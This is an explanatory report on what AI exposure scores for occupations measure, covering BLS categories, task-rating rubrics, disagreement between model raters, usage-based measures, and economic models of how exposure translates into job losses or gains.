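# What a High AI Exposure Score Means for Workers

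## What does an AI exposure score measure?

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Economists have built such scores since the 2010s, mostly for the United States. They usually compare an official description of the occupation's work with what AI can do, and turn the overlap into a number. The score measures only that overlap, not any effect on jobs or pay, but readers often take a high score as a forecast of layoffs or of higher productivity.

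The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts American jobs and projects their number ten years ahead, published its own exposure ratings on 27 August 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sort 831 occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. The technology news site TechInformed reported that 206 of them are in the top group, including customer service representatives and web developers. But BLS expects customer service jobs to decline and web developer jobs to grow. Its *Customer Service Representatives* profile projects a 5% fall in employment between 2025 and 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs out of 2,666,000. Its *Web Developers and Digital Designers* profile projects that the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4%, from 87,400 to 90,600, which is close to the 3.5% growth across all occupations in its *Employment Projections* (2026).

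The agency's reasons for the difference don't come from the rating. It expects better speech and language processing to let computers handle more customer enquiries. For web developers, it expects online retail to keep expanding and thinks AI tools may slow job growth without stopping it. These are cautious projections, not observed outcomes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the agency assumes that productivity will rise about as it has in the past, and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence. The projections therefore can't prove that exposure is harmless for web developers, but they show that the government's forecasters consider the same rating compatible with a fall in employment in one occupation and a rise in the other.

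### How BLS made its categories

BLS combined five measures that other researchers had published. Three are theoretical, meaning they rest on judgements of what AI could do. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could halve the time a task takes. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang put much the same question to an AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two measures are based on records of actual use. Massenkoff and McCrory, at the AI company Anthropic, matched the use of its model Claude to work tasks, and Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft did something similar with the assistant Copilot.

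These five inputs are not fully independent, because three of them rely on the same set of rules from 2023, the Eloundou framework. Eisfeldt and her co-authors borrowed that framework, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that the Eloundou ratings mark as ones AI could speed up.

To combine the five measures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) ranked occupations by percentile on each one. It then took the median of each occupation's three theoretical ranks and the median of its two usage ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. Some measures did not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other data.

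Ranking discards the size of the original scores. If AI could do twice as much of every job, each occupation would keep its rank and category. "Very high" means more exposed than most other occupations, so the label doesn't show how much of an occupation's work AI can do.

BLS says its categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. The categories also do not distinguish automation from augmentation. The agency adds that a low rating does not mean an occupation is safe.

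### Occupations, tasks and O*NET

In this literature, an occupation is a category of job, such as web developer, and a task is one of the activities that an official database lists for it. The database is nearly always the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), which has about 900 occupation profiles. The Department of Labor describes it as a set of nearly 277 descriptors of the knowledge, skills, abilities and activities that go with each occupation. Its information comes from people who hold the jobs, occupational experts and analysts, and sources such as job postings. The release that Eloundou and colleagues used contained 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupation titles, or about 19 per title.

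A single task entry can cover several activities. In My Next Move's *Customer Service Representatives*, a public profile that draws on O*NET, one entry covers talking to customers by telephone or in person to give product information, take orders, cancel accounts or get the details of a complaint. A rater has to give the whole entry one label, even though a chatbot might be able to cancel an account but fail to get the details of a complaint.

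O*NET also has a broader unit, the "detailed work activity", which many occupations can share. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of executing sales or other financial transactions, which both a casino cashier and an online merchant do. The cashier cashes cheques across a counter, while the merchant emails a confirmation. Only the merchant can do the activity entirely on a computer, so a single score for it must be wrong about one of them.

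More fundamentally, a job may not be the sum of its listed tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that a task list leaves out tacit knowledge, judgement, working relationships and the connections between tasks. Eloundou and colleagues had already acknowledged that their own analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people actually work.

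### The halved-time test

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, the non-profit OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. *GPTs are GPTs* argues that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. To score a task, a rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and access to a language model, and judges whether that worker could finish the task in half the time or less at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rater then picks a label for the task.

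- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time, or the quality would suffer. Repairing products that have failed an inspection falls here, as does anything that needs a high degree of human contact.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can halve the time. Typical cases are translating, writing or editing text and code, and summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone can't do it, but one can easily imagine software built around the model that could. Searching a company's own records is one case. Prescribing allergy medicine is another, because a model could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription while a doctor still made the decision.

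"GPTs are GPTs" first labeled tasks that need image tools separately, then included them in E2. The paper acknowledges that its 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It uses that threshold partly because raters could easily understand it, and it expects actual time savings to be lower than the ratings imply.

The authors labelled the plainly physical activities, and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 separately labelled every task. The human raters knew language models well but most of the occupations much less well, which the authors acknowledge as a weakness.

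People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed (labeled E1). But both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was a weak 0.22. On whether a task had any exposure, with or without added software, they agreed 82.1% of the time, and the correlation was a stronger 0.65. Their ratings matched well when averaged over whole occupations, so an occupation's score deserves more trust than the label on any one of its tasks.

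From the labels the authors computed three versions of the score. Write e1 for the share of an occupation's tasks with the label E1, and e2 for the share with E2. Then:

α = e1

β = e1 + 0.5 × e2

ζ = e1 + e2

The first (alpha) is a lower bound, which counts only what a language model alone can speed up. The last (zeta) is an upper bound, which assumes that all the software gets built. The paper mostly reports the middle version (beta), which gives software-dependent tasks half weight because the software would take further investment. Much of the analysis also gives tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones.

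The headline findings use β, which gives half weight to tasks that need extra software. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 10% threshold is low, because an occupation with 19 tasks meets it if a chatbot could speed up two of them, or if four could be sped up with extra software. The 19% figure depends heavily on the half weight. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed when counting the language model alone, but as many as 49% have half or more exposed when counting all the software and image tools too.

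The scores were generally higher for better-paid occupations and for those involving more programming and writing. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks under any of the measures.

These scores are estimates from 2023. At the time, the public could use GPT-3.5 models, and raters had to assume a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Reading longer documents and looking up current facts therefore counted as tasks that needed additional software. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so a rater who applied the same rules today would move many tasks from E2 to E1. That would double their weight in β even though the work itself had not changed. Lund and colleagues call the scores fixed snapshots and list studies from 2024 to 2026 that still build on them,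 including some by universities, AI companies and governments.

### What a score of 0.5 means in hours

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, each taking a tenth of the working week. A language model alone can halve the time for three of them, four more would need added software for the same saving, and the other three are unaffected. The middle score counts the four tasks that need added software at half weight, so it is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

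Suppose someone builds the software, and AI halves the time needed for all seven exposed tasks. Each of those tasks shrinks from 10% of the week to 5%, which saves 35% of working time, or 14 hours out of 40. The worker still does all ten tasks, so the score does not mean that half the job is gone.

The confusion is understandable, because two different halves are in play. One is the halving of task time, which decides whether a task counts as exposed. The other is the half weight on tasks that need software, which is a discount for investment that nobody has made yet. Neither is a share of the job that AI takes over. Small changes to the example show how loosely the score and the hours hang together:

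| What happens in the ten-task occupation | Middle score (β) | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves all seven exposed tasks | 0.5 | 35% |
| Nobody builds the added software, so AI halves only three tasks | 0.5 | 15% |
| The three unaffected tasks fill 60% of the week | 0.5 | 20% |
| AI does the seven exposed tasks with no human time at all | 0.5 | 70% |
| AI cuts every one of the ten tasks by 40%, and software adds nothing | 0 | 40% |

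The occupation in the bottom row scores zero because a 40% saving is below the 50% threshold, so every task is labeled E0, even though its workers save more time than those in the first row. The score in the third row results from counting tasks instead of hours. Eloundou and colleagues tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings and found little change in the overall results, but they concede that leaving importance out produces some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Presumably, a chatbot could help with several of the tasks on a barber's list, but cutting hair takes up most of the day.

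### Scores built on abilities

Some scores lack even this loose connection to time. Felten, Raj and Seamans based theirs on the abilities that O*NET lists for an occupation, such as understanding speech, rather than on its tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether each of ten AI applications was related to each ability. An occupation scores high when it depends on abilities that many of the applications relate to.

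That procedure doesn't measure whether AI could finish a piece of work, or how quickly. It also counts speech recognition as "related" to understanding speech whether the software replaces the person who listens or gives that person a transcript. Other scores called "AI exposure" can measure something different. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with the ones from this procedure, controlling for several other measures, they found mostly no correlation and suggested that the difference in approach might explain it.

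### From exposure to a lost job

Even a perfect exposure score would support only the first of four claims that people tend to run together.

The first is that AI can help with a task. This is a claim about technology, and the halved-time test addresses it directly.

The second claim is that someone uses AI for the task. A model that could halve the time for answering complaints saves no time at a firm that hasn't bought it, or where the rules require a person to answer. Measures of observed exposure draw on records of AI use, which are some evidence for this claim, but BLS cautions that the records do not show whether the workers in an occupation were the ones using AI. A shop owner who asks Claude to write code for the shop's website could add to the observed exposure of web developers even if no web developer used Claude.

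Eloundou and colleagues deliberately defined exposure to cover both automation and augmentation. In automation, AI does a task with little or no human input, as when a chatbot cancels an account by itself. In augmentation, AI helps a person who still does the task, such as a developer who corrects code that a model drafted, or it makes that person's other tasks more valuable.

Another claim is that the job changes. Task change means that an occupation survives but the people in it spend their time on different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that a new technology may change the mix of tasks in an occupation without affecting overall demand for it.

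The last claim is that AI displaces workers, meaning that demand for workers in an occupation falls. Employers may lay off workers or, less visibly, hire fewer new ones. Showing displacement requires employment and hiring data, because task ratings don't measure demand for workers.

Task change and displacement can also happen together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster on the agency's previous round of projections, describes chatbots that sort customers' problems by topic and difficulty and leave the harder ones to people. It adds that firms may need fewer representatives to serve a growing number of customers. The remaining representatives would spend more of their day on difficult cases.

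## Do the scores agree with each other and with how AI is used?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics built its categories from the medians of several measures. Taking a median makes sense when the measures are imperfect readings of one quantity, but less sense if they track different things or if a score changes a lot when someone else does the rating. Researchers have found both problems in exposure scores.

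### One rubric, several raters

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, rate the same O*NET tasks using the same halved-time rubric from Eloundou and colleagues. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a 3.6-fold spread. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), another paper on exposure, reports that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the task labels.

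The models mostly disagreed on the order of occupations, which wouldn't happen if some were simply stricter than others. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study, reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. It quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other".

Lund and colleagues report that disagreement was largest in supervisory jobs and in occupations that mix cognitive and physical tasks. The rubric gave stable results for purely physical or purely linguistic work. A likely reason for the disagreement is that a rater must choose one label even for a task that involves both kinds of work, such as inspecting a building site and writing up the faults.

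The choice of rater can also change the findings of research on jobs. Yin and colleagues used the models' scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed over time in more exposed and less exposed groups. The county-level estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's. In an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the second result as predicting employment gains, but an insignificant estimate doesn't support that claim. Still, the finding of job losses is a weak basis for any conclusion because it disappears when the rater changes.

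Scores from different models don't have to differ this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric, which rates how feasible it would be for AI to learn a task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The occupation scores from its main model had correlations of about 0.97 with those from two other models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So some of the instability comes from the wording of the older rubric. But the agreement shows only that the models apply the new rubric in the same way, and they could all be making the same mistake.

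A single model's labels can also change with its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that raising only the temperature, from 0 to 1, changed the label on more than 20% of occupation–task pairs.

They argue that raters should have to consult evidence. In their May 2026 design, software searches about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for passages relevant to each of O*NET's 18,796 occupation–task pairs. A model then labels the task using those passages and O*NET's survey data on the workplace. When the model had this evidence, changing its temperature setting altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. Where the labels with and without evidence differed, human annotators and AI judges preferred the evidence-based one in over 72% of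 cases.

The drop in random variation is a clear gain. The 72% is harder to interpret because the AI judges saw the written reasons as well as the labels, and reasons that cite sources can look better without being right. In a November follow-up paper, the same three researchers declined to count such comparisons as evidence because the ones they had run while developing their index used hand-picked items.

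### A decade of different scores

Scores from separate studies differ even more, partly because they concern different technologies. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared measures of computer use, routine work, machine learning, robots and language models. One score typically accounted for only about 7% of the variation in another (the median R² was 0.068), and some pairs were negatively correlated. The closest match was 49%, between two scores from the same study of patents.

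The researchers then tested whether the scores could predict who claims unemployment benefits. They had monthly claims by state and occupation from 2010 to 2020, and defined an occupation's unemployment risk as

benefit recipients ÷ (benefit recipients + people employed).

No single score predicted this well. In Frank, Ahn and Moro's 2023 preprint, the best one explained 10.7% of the variation. A combined model explained 29.8% on its own, according to Lund and colleagues, and added 18 percentage points to a model that already included education, skills, season and region.

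That is a substantial improvement, but the data end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they are not evidence about chatbots. They also cover only broad occupational groups. The regression used whatever weights best fitted the claims data, and in the preprint's full model several scores had negative weights, including one for suitability for machine learning. This means that a higher score went with lower unemployment risk when the other variables in the model were held constant. A combination like this can help with prediction but leave it unclear what "exposure" means.

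### Counting software that nobody has built

The November 2026 follow-up, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), traces much of the disagreement to one choice. The study used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate every O*NET task under a rubric rewritten for 2026 systems that can browse the web and use office software. It compared ratings made with and without evidence, and with and without calibration, which here means weighting the seven models so that their combined score follows recorded use of Claude as closely as possible.

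When given evidence, six of the seven newer models labeled more tasks as directly exposed to AI than GPT-4 did in 2023 (13.5%). But the newer models classed only 12% to 24% of tasks as needing added software or image tools, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4.

No data can show that the usual half weight for such tasks is correct, so the researchers recomputed their results with other weights. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

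| Weight on tasks that need added software | GPT-4 labels from 2023 | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (usual) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the count of highly exposed workers can range from 5.5 million to 74.1 million depending on the weight, even when judgments about what AI can do stay the same. The new index gives a higher count than the 2023 labels at a weight of 0 and a lower count at a weight of 1.

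Some occupations' scores changed a lot between the 2023 labels and the calibrated index. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Calibration lowers the scores of low-paid jobs in particular, because it fits the index to the behaviour of Claude's users, who do a lot of computing and other well-paid office work. Of the lowest-paid fifth of workers, 4.7% are in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 labels, compared with only 0.5% on the calibrated index. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do, as opposed to where people use it.

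### How Anthropic measures observed exposure

Records of how people use AI offer a check that depends less on a rater's imagination. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used such records to build the measure that Anthropic calls observed exposure. They matched Claude traffic, including direct calls from companies' own software, to O*NET tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) dates the records to August and November 2025.

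A task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 work-related records, about 0.0025% of the traffic, and Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed, with or without added software. The score then depends on how people use Claude for the task. Fully automated use counts as 1, augmented use counts as 0.5, and a mixture falls in between. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by Claude's estimate of the share of working time each task takes.

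Take again the occupation with ten equally long tasks and a theoretical score of 0.5, and suppose the records of Claude use look like this:

| Tasks | Theoretical label | Work-related use of Claude | Adds to theoretical score | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | Frequent, automated | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Direct | Below the threshold | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | With added software | Frequent, augmented | 0.1 | 0.1 |
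| 2 | With added software | Below the threshold | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | None | Frequent, automated | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | None | Below the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | | | **0.5** | **0.3** |

People use Claude heavily for five of the ten tasks, yet observed exposure is only 0.3. One of the five counts for nothing because raters in 2023 thought AI could not speed it up. Two others count half because a person still does the work. If people handed those two over completely, the score would rise to 0.4, even though Claude would be helping with the same tasks. The observed score can exceed the theoretical one because a task that needs added software counts half in the theoretical score but fully in the observed score once its use is automated.

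Anthropic put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33% across computer and mathematical occupations. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of US workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

Only part of the gap between 94% and 33% is work that AI could take over but hasn't yet. Anthropic's example is authorising drug refills, which the 2023 raters marked as fully exposed but which doesn't appear in Claude's records. The report mentions legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks as possible reasons for such gaps. Another part of the gap comes from how observed exposure is calculated. If people used Claude for every exposed computing task but always stayed involved, observed exposure would still reach only about half. The measure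 also excludes work that people do with a competitor's model or a specialised legal or medical product.

The theoretical ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 do predict which tasks people never bring to Claude. They rated 97% of the tasks that appeared in Anthropic's records as feasible, compared with about 56% of all tasks. Among feasible tasks, the 2023 ratings do little to predict which ones have substantial Claude use. Mouchel and colleagues measured how often a task with substantial use had a higher rating than one without it, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 54% for the 2023 ratings and between 64% and 67% for the versions of their new index.

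### What workers report

Company records describe conversations rather than workers, but *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers directly. The survey was nationally representative of the US and ran in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents saw the ten most important O*NET work activities for their occupation, ticked the ones they regularly did, and then marked those for which they had used generative AI. The adoption rate for each activity is the number of people who used AI for it divided by the number who regularly did it.

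The researchers call AI use "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. People with the same job title, and so the same exposure score, often differ in whether they use AI.

Exposure scores explained 5% to 53% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Adoption in clerical and administrative jobs was lower than their scores would suggest, which the researchers think may reflect limited technical skills and compliance and privacy rules. Jobs with high adoption despite low scores tended to give workers a lot of autonomy.

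Bick and colleagues also compared their survey data on tasks with chat records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The main cause seems to be that software classifies each chat from its text, usually without knowing the user's occupation. The software classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, an activity that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers. Lawyers and scientists also edit, but O*NET treats editing a contract as part of drafting legal documents and editing a paper as part of writing up research. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey.

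This is a serious problem for observed exposure, and the researchers list Anthropic's measure among those it probably makes inaccurate. Designing computer systems is also over-represented, which may inflate programmers' scores.

The survey also has limits. It records only whether a worker uses AI for an activity, so someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who delegates the whole job. It also misses automation that workers never see. When a company's software sends customer enquiries straight to a model, customer service representatives have no AI use to report, but the traffic can appear in Anthropic's data, which may be the better source for this kind of automation.

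Anthropic has since asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. It launched the survey in April 2026 and linked the responses to users' Claude usage up to early June. Anthropic calls this share reported exposure. On average, it was above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure, and it rose with both across occupations. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work.

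Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to handle a larger share of their tasks in twelve months, and over a third thought it would handle most or nearly all of them. These respondents differ from typical workers, since about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and the survey left out infrequent AI users. People who use AI a lot may know better than others what it can do, or they may have work that suits it.

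### Why scores age

Each of these measures describes AI at a particular date, and AI has changed quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Lund and colleagues were still citing that figure in 2026 as a baseline for what AI can demonstrably do. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

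The index covers projects that people can do remotely, so it can't replace a score for nurses or electricians, but it does show how outdated a fixed score can become.

If rerunning the old rubric with a new model produces higher scores, AI may have improved, or the new model may just tend to give higher scores. Yin and colleagues found a 3.6-fold difference between models of roughly the same generation, large enough to hide a great deal of real change. To measure progress, researchers would need to keep the raters and rules constant and update only the evidence. The pipeline behind *Who Counts as Exposed?* partly does this by keeping dated releases and rating a task again only when the most relevant passages about it have changed.

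Usage data go out of date too. The observed-exposure figures are based on records from 2025, and by mid-2026 Anthropic reported that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use Claude, because more sessions were long tasks that the model carries out on its own. Observed exposure also excludes any task that the 2023 raters thought infeasible, so it will miss new uses wherever those raters underestimated AI.

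### A ranking, a level or a forecast

A score is most dependable as a rough ranking. When software-dependent tasks get the usual half weight, the calibrated index of Mouchel and colleagues puts occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation drops to 0.54 when those tasks count for nothing. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* starts from a different question but also ranks computer and mathematical work highest, office work next and construction lowest. Yin and colleagues found unstable rankings, which may be partly because each of their scores came from a single model, while the calibrated index averages several. It is reasonable to say that paralegals are more exposed than roofers, but whether accountants are more exposed than advertising managers may depend on which model is used.

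Exposure levels are much less reliable. A statement such as "28% of workers are highly exposed" means little without knowing who or what rated the jobs, when they were rated, and how much weight the score gives to software that hasn't been built yet. In the IZA World of Labor piece, Yin recommends publishing a range of estimates from different methods, which seems the least a policy document should do.

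Little evidence so far supports using the scores as forecasts. Anthropic found that the government's projection of an occupation's job growth to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, but it found no such link for theoretical exposure alone. The link is slight, and it is with another forecast rather than with actual job gains or losses.

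## Why can the same score go with fewer jobs or more?

If AI saves time on half of an occupation's tasks, the number of workers employers want afterwards depends on how the saving affects prices, how much more customers buy, and what work is left. The task ratings don't measure any of these things. So the Bureau of Labor Statistics can place customer service representatives and web developers in the same top exposure category while expecting customer service jobs to decline and web developer jobs to grow.

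### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Many economists start by modelling production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or capital (machines and software). Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use this model in *Automation and New Tasks* to separate three effects of technology on the demand for labour.

The displacement effect occurs when tasks move from people to capital, so a firm needs fewer hours of work for each unit it produces. The productivity effect occurs because capital does those tasks more cheaply, so output grows and firms need more labour for the tasks people still do. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as the database design and computer security work that arrived with computers. The two economists had earlier calculated that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where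 job titles or tasks had changed.

An exposure score relates only to the displacement effect. Raters compare a list of existing tasks with what AI can do, so the score doesn't account for how far costs will fall or for tasks that don't exist yet.

In this model, the effect on jobs depends heavily on how much money the technology saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the technologies most dangerous to employment are the "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their 2019 example is automated customer service, which had displaced human representatives even though most people thought it was poor. A chatbot that settles complaints well and cheaply would have a larger productivity effect. But the extra demand for labour may not reach the representatives, because it goes to tasks people still do, which may be in another occupation, industry or town.

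Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered labour demand by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two nearly cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Over those three decades, the gap between them cut labour demand by about 10%. Labour demand here means the total wage bill, so some of the loss may have been lower pay instead of fewer jobs.

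The estimates are based on the share of each industry's income that goes to workers, adjusted for wages and the price of capital, not on direct observation of tasks. The method counts any fall in that share beyond what the adjustment explains as displacement, and any such rise as reinstatement. This assumes competitive markets. If firms gained the power to hold down wages or raise prices, the method would count the resulting fall in workers' share as automation.

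### Demand in numbers

The ten-task occupation from the start of this report saved 35% of its working time. Suppose that labour is the firm's only cost and that the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. The price falls by 35% too, to 0.65 of its old level. How much more customers then buy depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Write ε for it and treat it as constant. Sales grow by a factor of 0.65 to the power −ε, each unit takes 0.65 as much labour as before, and so

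new employment ÷ old employment = 0.65 × 0.65^(−ε) = 0.65^(1 − ε).

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the extra sales use up all the saved time and employment doesn't change. Employment falls when the elasticity is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

Few firms have labour as their only cost. If labour makes up 60% of the total and the other 40% doesn't change, the price falls only to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79 of its old level. Because customers get a smaller price cut for the same saving in labour, the break-even elasticity rises from 1 to about 1.8.

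| Demand elasticity | Change in employment if labour is the whole cost | Change in employment if labour is 60% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −35% | −35% |
| 0.5 | −19% | −27% |
| 1 | 0% | −18% |
| 1.5 | +24% | −7% |
| 2 | +54% | +4% |

The exposure score is the same in every cell.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the Substack newsletter aleximas, gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each of them make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If they buy far more at the lower price, the firm may hire more workers.

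The calculation rests on several assumptions, and most of them make the outlook for jobs look better. One is that the firm passes the full saving on to customers. If it keeps half as profit, the price falls by 17.5%, and even with labour as the whole cost the break-even elasticity is about 2.2. Another is that the AI is free. If software fees take up 25 of the 35 percentage points, the price falls by only 10% and the break-even elasticity rises above 4. In that case AI is a so-so technology, one that removes as much labour as a good technology but gives customers little reason to buy more.

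The example also assumes that wages, working hours and quality stay constant and that every firm in the industry adopts the technology. If only one firm adopts it, that firm can win customers from its rivals and hire more workers, even as the occupation as a whole shrinks. One company's growing headcount is therefore weak evidence about employment in the occupation.

Many exposed workers don't make what their employer sells. If accounts clerks' pay is 5% of the cost of a car, a 35% saving on their time cuts the cost of the car by less than 2%. Car sales would need an elasticity of about 24 to keep all the clerks employed, which isn't plausible. Their jobs depend instead on whether the carmaker wants more accounting once accounting costs less, perhaps weekly reports instead of monthly ones.

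### Bank tellers and farm workers

Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that gained jobs. The economist David Autor gives the figures in a 2015 article, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* The United States had about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010, although the number of cash machines quadrupled to roughly 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run. The number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but the number of urban branches grew by more than 40%.

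The bank teller case is weaker than its fame suggests. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so the lower cost of running a branch wasn't the only cause. Tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even while their number rose, and their number has fallen since 2010 as customers moved their banking online.

Farming, by contrast, lost jobs. In the same article, Autor reports that 41% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and 2% in 2000, a drop far too large for the growth of the workforce to offset. Machinery made food much cheaper to produce, but people eat only so much, so demand could not grow as fast as output per worker.

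In an earlier stage of farm mechanisation, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread in the mid-19th century. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Economic activity was also moving into industry, which already paid a larger share of its income to labour, and that share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. Demand for labour across the economy increased. These figures measure shares of income, not numbers of jobs, and a farmhand would have had to change trade, and often home, to benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no shift of comparable strength in American data since 1987.

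### When one task depends on another

The calculations so far add up a job's tasks and assume that saving time on one doesn't affect the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. An O-ring is the kind of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used the name for production in which one bad step can ruin everything, so the qualities of the steps are multiplied rather than added.

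Suppose a job has four equally important tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. At first each task gets a quarter of the day. Set the quality of each at 1, so that output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Now a machine takes over one task at the same quality, and the worker spreads the day over the other three. Each of those gets a third of the day instead of a quarter, so its quality rises to 4/3. Output becomes

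1 × (4/3) × (4/3) × (4/3) ≈ 2.4.

If the tasks were separate, freeing a quarter of the day would raise output by only a third. The rest of the gain comes from what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism, in which the worker does fewer tasks and does each of them better. In this example, output would be no lower than before even if the machine did its task at only 42% of the worker's former quality.

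Automating a second task raises output to 4, and automating a third leaves it there, with the worker now spending the whole day on one task at four times the original quality. Automating the last task removes the gain from the worker's focus, and output falls back to 1 because all four machines work at the original quality. The firm would automate the last task only if it valued the saved wage more than the lost output, or if a machine could match a person who does only that task all day. A worker can therefore become more valuable with each round of automation until the last, which ends the job. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds the same reversal in whole economies, where demand for the remaining human work rises while a complex task is partly automated and falls once automation is complete.

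The figure of 2.4 depends on quality rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a contract rarely makes it twice as good. If quality grows only with the square root of the time, output rises to about 1.5.

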